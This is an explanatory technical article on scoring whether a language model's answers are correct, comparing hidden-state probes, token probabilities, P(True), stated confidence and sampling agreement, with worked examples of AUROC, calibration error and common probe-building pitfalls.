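# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct: hidden-state probes compared with stated confidence and output probabilities

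## What are the three signals, and how is a predictor of correctness scored?

A large language model is a neural network that answers a question by producing text one small piece at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers in uncertainty estimation try to give each answer a score that rises with its chance of being correct. A user could check the low-scoring answers by hand, and a program could withhold them or pass the question to a stronger model.

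A score that predicts whether a model's answer is correct can come from three signals. A small classifier, called a probe, can compute it from the model's internal activations. A formula can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output. Or someone can ask the model how sure it is. All three signals come from different points in the same computation.

### One question, from tokens to answer

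Take the question "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" The software around the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Today's language models are nearly all transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions to each token's vector. An attention block brings in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. If $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

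$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \text{attention}_{\ell,i} + \text{feedforward}_{\ell,i}$$

This vector is the *hidden state*, also called an activation, and there is one for every token at every layer. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token question produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers. These hidden states are not equally informative, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden states can draw on the whole question.

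After the final layer the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a large matrix. The product is one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are the *logits*, $z_k$. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only "Astana" and "Almaty", with logits of 3 and 2, the softmax would give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The software then picks the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until it picks a special end marker, and the tokens produced before the marker are the answer.

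### Where each signal comes from

A probe is usually little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state, with weights that researchers fit on answers already marked right or wrong. Researchers also choose which hidden states to use. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, averaged hidden states over a span ending 48 tokens into the model's reasoning.

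Output probabilities come one step later, after the softmax. The simplest score based on them is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Stated confidence comes later still, when the user asks for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". The model generates this text the same way it generated the answer. In a hybrid method called P(True), the user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" instead of the written reply.

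Most comparisons add a fourth signal, sampling agreement. The experimenter asks the same question several times with random sampling and measures how much the answers agree. "Astana" and "It's Astana" are different strings with the same meaning, so many versions first group the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are across these groups. In the version that counts answers, it is 0 if ten samples all mean Astana and about 0.50 if eight mean Astana and two mean Almaty.

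In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sort methods by the access they need, which varies widely.

| Signal | Where it is read | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | Inside the stack of layers | Weights or activations |
| Output probability | After the softmax | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | After the softmax, following a second question | Token probabilities |
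| Stated confidence | In the written reply | Text only |
| Sampling agreement | Across several written replies | Text only, several runs |

Anyone who can prompt a model can use the text-only signals. Only some commercial services return token probabilities. Hidden states are available only to the model's owner and to people running an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters anyone can download.

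### What counts as correct

Testing any of these scores requires a *correctness label* for each answer, $y = 1$ if it is right and $y = 0$ if it is wrong. The simplest method is exact match, which compares the answer with a reference string or number. Code can be checked with unit tests, small programs that test whether it behaves as specified, and Kirin labelled logic puzzles with a truth-table checker. For free text, experimenters measure word overlap with a reference answer or ask a second language model to judge the answer against the reference. All of these methods are judged against human annotation, which is expensive.

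Every grading method makes mistakes. An exact-match grader with "Astana" on file as Kazakhstan's capital would mark "Nur-Sultan" wrong, although that was the city's official name from 2019 to 2022. The choice of grader can also greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap grader counted 25.9% of the answers to 790 questions as correct, and a judging model counted 54.6%. The length limit on answers can affect the labels too. Kirin found that 60.6% of a model's answers to grade-school maths problems counted as correct when it could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could parse were correct. A probe trained on answers written under the lower limit would partly learn to predict which ones get cut off.

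Researchers rarely check automated graders against human judgement. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 relied on automated graders, but only 14 of those compared the grader with people. Ghosh and colleagues found that humans agreed with their graders on 195 of 200 outputs. All five disagreements were correct maths answers that the symbolic grader had rejected because of formatting, so that grader agreed with humans 90% of the time.

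Label errors put a ceiling on every accuracy figure in this field. The most common such figure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a score places a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that label errors unrelated to the score pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. Counting pairs gives the size of the pull. If a share $a$ of the answers labelled correct really are correct, and a share $b$ of those labelled wrong really are wrong, then

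$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a flawless predictor measures 0.90 and a true 0.80 measures 0.74.

Labeling errors that correlate with the predictor's score are worse, because they can change which method ranks best. Santilli and colleagues traced one case to answer length. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and a popular word-overlap measure also gives long answers lower marks, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. A predictor that only counted tokens was competitive when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when they came from a judging model.

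Ilia and Aziz found that replacing human labels with automated graders often hurts the best scores most. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ambiguous trivia questions. Against human labels, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.79, and plain predictive entropy, the weakest score they tried, had 0.52. Under the poorest automated graders, P(True) fell to an average of 0.42 and entropy rose to 0.62, which reversed their order. That reversal rests on about a hundred questions and on graders too poor to use. Good graders lowered P(True)'s AUROC by only 0.06.

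The label can describe either a single answer or the model's expected accuracy on a question. If a model answers a question correctly in seven random draws out of ten, each answer is labeled 0 or 1, but the expected accuracy is 0.7. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate targets. A predictor that outputs 0.7 for every draw matches the expected accuracy exactly, but its average squared error on single answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. To reduce that error, it would have to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

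### Ranking and calibration, on six answers

Suppose a model answers six questions, four correctly and two wrongly. One predictor uses only the model's overall accuracy, so it gives every answer a two-in-three probability of being correct. The other scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but all its scores are very high.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
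| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Constant predictor | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shifted predictor | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

For ranking, write $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give the usual convention that a tie earns half credit:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_i = s_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

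There are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The shifted predictor gives the correct answer the higher score in all eight, so its AUROC is 1. The constant predictor ties on all eight and has an AUROC of 0.5. If answer 5 had scored 0.94, it would have ranked above answer 4, and the shifted predictor's AUROC would have dropped to 7/8. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

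Calibration asks something else, namely whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), in the form used by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

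$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

All six of the constant predictor's scores fall into one bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both two thirds, so its ECE is 0. With ten equal bins, the shifted predictor's top four scores average 0.96 in a bin where every answer is right, a gap of 0.04. Its bottom two average 0.88 in a bin where every answer is wrong, a gap of 0.88. Its ECE is (4 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.88)/6 = 0.32, which is poor.

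The *Brier score* combines both concerns. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the label, so lower is better, and it splits into three parts, as Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{resolution} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \bar{y}\bigr)^2$$

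Here $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy, also called the base rate, and uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which depends on the answers alone. Reliability, despite its name, is an error and should be small. Resolution should be large: it grows when the bins differ in how often their answers are right. (Binning leaves a small remainder when scores vary within a bin.)

| Measure | Constant predictor | Shifted predictor |
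|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.32 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.26 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.26 |

So the predictor that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly has the worse Brier score, but this is easy to correct. Guo and colleagues describe Platt scaling, which uses a set of labelled answers to fit a multiplier and an offset for the scores. As long as the multiplier is positive, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, while the ECE can fall substantially. Rescaling can't make the constant predictor rank answers, because any formula applied to six identical scores returns six identical scores. Good ranking is therefore harder to obtain than good calibration, at least where labelled answers of the right kind exist to fit the correction.

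The same pattern appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and sampling agreement had 0.070, so stated confidence looked better on calibration alone. But it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After calibration, the stated confidences were mostly close to the base rate, much like the constant predictor's. ECE also depends on the number of bins. The study's probe, trained to predict disagreement between samples rather than correctness, had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

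### Answering only some of the questions

In practice a score often serves to decide which answers to release. This is *selective answering*: the system answers when the score clears a threshold and abstains otherwise. If it releases $C$ correct and $E$ wrong answers out of $N$ questions, then, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines them,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C + E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C + E}$$

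Accuracy at a given coverage is one minus the selective risk. At a coverage of four answers in six, the shifted predictor accepts only correct answers, so its accuracy is 100%. The constant predictor's four answers are chosen at random, so its accuracy is 67% on average. Papers report results at a single coverage or over the whole range. Kirin's probe, for instance, raised accuracy on the accepted answers by 4.2 points at 70% coverage. The area under the risk–coverage curve covers the whole range. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the average risk over the top one, top two and so on up to all $N$ answers. This area is 0.09 for the shifted predictor and 0.33 on average for random picks.

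Calibration matters again here, because these figures assume that somebody has already found the right threshold. Suppose a correct answer gains 0.2 points, a wrong one loses 0.8 and staying silent gains nothing. Answering then raises the expected total whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. The constant predictor never reaches 0.8, so the system stays silent and finishes on 0. The shifted predictor exceeds 0.8 on all six answers, so the system finishes on 4 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.8. A threshold of 0.9 would have given +0.8, but finding that threshold takes labelled answers to questions much like those the system will face, because the predictor's scores alone are not enough to identify it.

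## How is a correctness probe built?

Researchers fit a correctness probe with ordinary statistics. Most of the important decisions come earlier, when they collect the answers and choose which hidden state to save for each one.

### Two early predictors

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model at the question's last token and trained it to predict this share. On new trivia questions, P(IK) from a 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. They credit Owain Evans with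 noticing that the target can be high even when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that cannot tell composites from primes might pick a random whole number up to 100 when asked for a composite one. It would be right about three quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75.

Training this predictor changed the whole model, including its hidden states, whereas a probe in today's sense leaves the model frozen, so any signal it picks up was already there. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran true and false statements through two frozen models and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that the network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and that Azaria and Mitchell tried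 five of the language model's 32 layers, training on five topics and testing on a sixth.

A correctness probe needs training answers that the model itself wrote. Researchers can write thousands of false statements, such as "Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan", without running a model. That statement is false for every model, but whether a model gets the capital right depends on the model and, if the software samples its answers, on chance. A researcher can also make a false statement by swapping in any wrong city, while a model's wrong answers are usually ones to which it gave a high probability. A classifier that catches random substitutions may therefore miss the model's own mistakes.

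### The recipe, on 444 programming tasks

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses the standard method on a small scale. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. It wrote one program for each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with unit tests, and 178 programs (40.1%) passed.

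Many experimenters drop some answers at this point. Kirin, for instance, left out about a quarter of the answers to a set of logic puzzles because the parser found no final answer in them. The AUROC then covers only the remaining answers, but a deployed system will also have to handle answers like those left out.

Di Cicco next ran the model over each prompt and saved the hidden state at the last prompt token for each of layers 29 to 36. For each layer, this gives a table with 444 rows and 2,560 columns, plus a column of labels. Di Cicco trained the probe on a random 80% of the rows and tested it on the other 20%.

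The first step is to standardise each column of the table by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training rows only. Without this step, the penalty described below would fall hardest on columns with small values, which need larger weights to have the same effect. Di Cicco then used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the columns with a smaller set of combinations that keep 95% of the variance. This step is optional and can lose useful information, because PCA keeps whatever varies most, whether or not it predicts anything. Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features such as answer length. The surface features kept about 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe scored like one using the hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards fixed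 the problem.

The probe itself is a logistic regression. If $z_i$ is the processed vector for answer $i$, the predicted probability that the answer is correct is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z_i + b)}}$$

and fitting means finding the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$L(w, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - \hat{p}_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

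The sum is the *cross-entropy*, which penalizes confident mistakes. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. The last term is the *L2 penalty*, which keeps the weights small. It matters a lot here because there are 2,560 columns and only about 355 training rows. With so many columns, some weighted sum will almost always separate the training answers labeled correct from those labeled wrong, even with shuffled labels. A perfect score on the training answers is therefore not evidence that the probe can predict correctness on new ones.

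Di Cicco chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by five-fold cross-validation within the training rows, fitting on four parts and scoring the fifth in rotation. The strongest of the five candidate penalties was chosen most often. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fixed the penalty strength in advance for 7,227 trivia answers. The probes in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also used balanced class weights, which give correct and wrong answers equal total weight however many there are of each. This keeps the majority class from dominating the fit but shifts the predicted probabilities away from the true base rate, so they need recalibrating before they can be read as the chance that an answer is correct.

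Di Cicco repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits, and the average test AUROC was 0.881. (Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising hard questions.)

The method changes slightly when the target is the model's expected accuracy on a question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from small models and 5 from a larger one. They fitted a linear regression to the share of correct answers, replacing cross-entropy with squared error and keeping the same L2 penalty.

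### Which token to read

A probe on the last prompt token predicts correctness before the model starts its answer, so a program could use the score to send the question to another model instead. But if the model answers one question ten times, the hidden state at that token is the same every time, and so is the score. The probe's AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers to a single question is therefore exactly 0.5.

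The last prompt token usually belongs to the markers that chat software adds after the question to close the user's turn and open the model's. Any of these tokens can draw on the whole question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among several of them.

A probe needs a hidden state from the answer itself to distinguish between two answers to the same question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) investigated which hidden state to use. They let four models write freely and trained linear probes at different tokens. These included the *exact answer tokens*, which they define as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens that spell "Hartford". They used a language model to find these tokens. The table gives the AUROC for two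 of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (WinoBias) and maths problems.

| Token | Mistral 7B: trivia | pronouns | maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | pronouns | maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

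Probing the exact answer token gives the best score in every column, ahead of the last token of the response by 0.02 to 0.18. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe at every position, they found a strong signal right after the prompt. It weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again towards the end. On Mistral's trivia answers, probing the last token of the response worked less well than probing the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A probe's mediocre score may therefore be due only to the choice of token.

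The token just after the answer did about as well as the answer's own last token, and *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* includes that position among the four it compares. Either choice requires a short answer that software can find in the text, which a 40-line program doesn't have. The model has also done most of its computation by the time the answer token exists, so the probe can check the answer but can't save that computation.

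### Which layer to read

Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the middle to later layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that correctness probes also peaked in the middle of the network in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, while probes that separated refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the deepest block. The best layer therefore depends on what the probe is meant to predict, and researchers usually search for it.

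Searching for the best layer may matter less than it seems. Across Di Cicco's eight layers, the cross-validated AUROC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. Layer 30 scored highest in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, so the best layer depended largely on which tasks were in the training set. Layers 29 and 30 are also among the shallowest of the eight. A layer nearer the middle of the model might have done better, but Di Cicco did not save any.

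A small software fault, such as a duplicated start-of-text marker, can harm a probe far more than a poor choice of layer. Chat templates already insert this marker, and some code adds a second one when it tokenizes the result. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a Mistral probe that scored an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance, with the duplicated marker. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer the search selected.

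### Do larger probes do better?

A linear probe at one layer and one token uses very little of what the model computed. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built a much larger probe called Gnosis. Its inputs are the final layer's hidden states for every token of the question and answer, and the model's attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. Using only the final layer's hidden states avoids storing those of the other layers.

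Responses vary in length, so Gnosis compresses the hidden states to 192 positions and each attention map to a 256 × 256 grid. One small network turns the hidden states into a single vector. A second does the same for the attention maps, using learned filters like those used on images and hand-written statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads. A third network combines the two vectors into a probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million trainable parameters, while a linear probe on a raw hidden state of Di Cicco's model would have 2,561. Ghasemabadi and Niu kept the language model frozen and trained Gnosis with cross-entropy on about 14,000 maths problems, with two answers each, and 40,000 trivia questions.

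On answers from Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on competition maths, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic exam questions outside its training data. A small neural network given only the final answer token's hidden state scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the same three tests. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the whole response rather than of its final token.

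The comparison doesn't fully support that claim, because it includes no linear probe, let alone one at the best layer and answer token. Ghasemabadi and Niu's own ablations also suggest a different reading. On maths, Gnosis reached 0.92 with either the hidden states or the attention maps alone. On trivia, the hidden states alone matched the full system's 0.87, while the attention maps alone reached 0.78. On the exam questions, the attention maps did slightly better, with 0.80 to the hidden states' 0.78. When Ghasemabadi and Niu replaced the hidden-state encoder with simple pooling over all tokens and a small network, the maths score fell from 0.92 to 0.82, below the single-token network's 0.86. More tokens helped only when the probe could learn which ones to weight, as one would expect if the signal is concentrated in a few places, which is what Orgad and colleagues found.

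In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead extended the probe across all layers at one token. Their classifier was 75.1% accurate at predicting whether Llama 2's trivia answers were right, against 59.6% for the Azaria–Mitchell classifier. Most of the gain came not from the extra layers but from a *contrastive loss*, a training term that pulls together the vectors of answers with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Without that term, accuracy fell to 62.7%, and across six datasets the lead over the older classifier shrank to between 0.6 and 4.3 points.

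Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same kind of hidden state doesn't reliably help. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two in 15 settings for maths and code. The linear probe did better in 11, tied in one and did worse in three. Its score was much lower in one of those three, 0.64 against 0.76, when the model reasoned at length before answering maths questions. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested sequence models and automatic token selection on generated programs and found no consistent gain over single-token probes, which reached 0.90 at best. On this evidence, a more complex probe is hard to justify unless it beats a linear probe at a well-chosen layer and token.

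### Three faults that inflate results

Suppose a model answers every question four times and an experimenter splits the answers at random into training and test sets. Most questions in the test set will then also have answers in the training set. If the model nearly always gets a certain question right, a probe can score well on it by recognising the question, without detecting any sign of correctness that would carry over to new questions. Splitting by question, so that all answers to a question fall in the same set, prevents this.

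How the data is split into training and test sets can change a result considerably. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a difference between two groups of cases was 0.085 when the data was split by reasoning trace and 0.037 when it was split by problem. Reworded variants of one question should also stay in the same set, because a probe trained on one variant may recognise the others.

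Leakage can also push a score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. After a random split, a probe at layer 8 gave many test items the label of their twin in the training set and was right only 24.4% of the time, against 56% when pairs stayed together. Choosing a layer from the leaky scores would have meant choosing on noise. Not every dataset leaks. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes for errors in reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 on each of five models. Comparing the two kinds of split takes little work, so there is little reason to skip it.

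Another fault is that a probe meant to predict correctness before the model answers may be given text that already contains the answer. Kirin at first gave the probe all of each response up to its "final answer" line. A later audit found that 871 of 1,557 responses (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The problem was worse on grade-school maths, where Kirin ended the text at the correct number if it appeared before that line, so the text's length depended on the label the probe had to predict. The original test therefore could not have shown an early signal, but a cleaner test did. It used only the first 48 tokens of responses in which a detector had found no answer so far. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.782 at the final-answer line on the same questions.

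The last fault is choosing the layer on the test set. Di Cicco avoided it by selecting the layer and penalty together within each training portion, then scoring the selected combination once on the untouched test tasks. Reporting the layer with the best test score tends to overstate performance, because that score is the highest of several noisy estimates. With 50 correct and 50 wrong test answers, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of 32 independent useless scores would average about 0.62. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are far from independent. It would have been close to zero on Di Cicco's flat stretch of layers. The inflation grows when the search also covers token positions and penalty strengths, and when the test set is small.

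## How are output probabilities and stated confidence read, and what distorts them?

Output probabilities and stated confidence are appealing largely because they need no training. An experimenter still has to decide how to combine several token probabilities into one number, or how to word the request for a percentage. Those decisions can change which answers look doubtful, and even which of the two signals looks better.

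### One answer, several probabilities

Suppose a model answers question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $p_t = P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability it gave to token $t$. The usual scores are the sequence probability, its length-normalised form (a geometric mean), the minimum token probability and the mean token entropy:

$$P_{\text{seq}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t, \qquad P_{\text{norm}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Bigr)^{1/n}, \qquad P_{\min} = \min_t p_t$$

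$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum in the entropy is over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Many papers report perplexity, which is $1/P_{\text{norm}}$, so it gives the same ranking in reverse.

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, a paper could report any of four numbers as the model's confidence in it: the sequence probability (0.36), the geometric mean (0.71), the minimum (0.5) or the first token's probability (0.9). Entropy also depends on the tokens the model did not choose. At the third token, the entropy is 0.69 nats if the remaining 0.5 of probability is on one alternative, but 2.65 nats if it is spread evenly over fifty.

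The scores also put answers in different orders:

| Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Ten tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Five tokens at 0.99, then one at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The ten-token answer ranks last by sequence probability but first by geometric mean and by minimum token probability. Sequence probability is a product, so it shrinks with every extra token. The geometric mean removes this length penalty, but it can stay high when one doubtful token is averaged with many likely ones. For example, the third row could be a full sentence in which only the last word, a city's name, was in doubt. The minimum would reflect the doubt about that word, but in a long answer it may instead come from a harmless choice of phrasing.

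Phrasing also distorts the probabilities of short answers. A model might give "Astana" a probability of 0.4, "It's Astana" 0.3 and "The capital is Astana" 0.2. Together, these give one meaning a probability of 0.9, but no single string scores above 0.4. Semantic entropy avoids this problem but requires several runs.

P(True) avoids both problems because it depends on a single token. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compute it for models that answer questions about images as

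$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This calculation ignores the probability assigned to other replies, such as "probably".

### Asking for a number

A widely used prompt from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asks for only the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct, with no other words. They also tried asking for the probability in a second message, and asking for up to four guesses with a probability for each. Other researchers use a scale from 0 to 100 or a list of phrases. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, offered ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The coarsest prompts ask only whether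 the model is certain, or let it decline to answer. These replies sort answers only into accepted and rejected, so researchers can't raise the threshold later.

Models use few of the values that a finer confidence scale offers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on three question sets. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

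Clustering limits the AUROC because a correct and a wrong answer with the same stated confidence earn only half credit. If a model states 95% confidence for 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 85% confidence for all the rest, its AUROC is 0.60. Which of the two values a model states can also depend on cues unrelated to self-assessment. Yoon and colleagues found that some models stated 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the listed options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to choose the nearest one.

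Changing the confidence scale helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to task performance, and found that a 0–20 scale did better than 0–100 for every model. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, they computed both the numerator and denominator from the stated confidences, so the ratio is not a clean comparison with task performance. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the replies, which stayed near the top.

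### Did stated confidence beat token probability?

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models trained on human feedback and concluded that their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their output probabilities. On trivia questions, using stated confidence instead of output probabilities lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for four guesses instead of one helped much more on science questions, lowering ChatGPT's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065.

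Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with a form of sampling agreement rather than with token probabilities, which many of the commercial services did not return. They sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. Stated confidence won mainly on calibration. On the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which depends on ranking, the two were close for ChatGPT (0.879 for stated confidence, 0.869 for agreement) and GPT-4 (0.937 and 0.950), and agreement was clearly ahead for Llama 2 (0.793 and 0.865).

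Later results were less favorable to stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites two of them: Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found sampling agreement better than stated confidence. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models' stated scores were far above their actual accuracy and were only partly explained by token probability.

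### The same answers, scored in different contexts

Kim and Kang showed that such disagreements can arise from measurement alone. They ran five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. Each model answered every question once under Tian and colleagues' prompt, so each answer had a stated probability and a correctness label. They then kept the answers, stated probabilities and labels fixed, and changed only the text placed before each answer when computing the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

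| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that had produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

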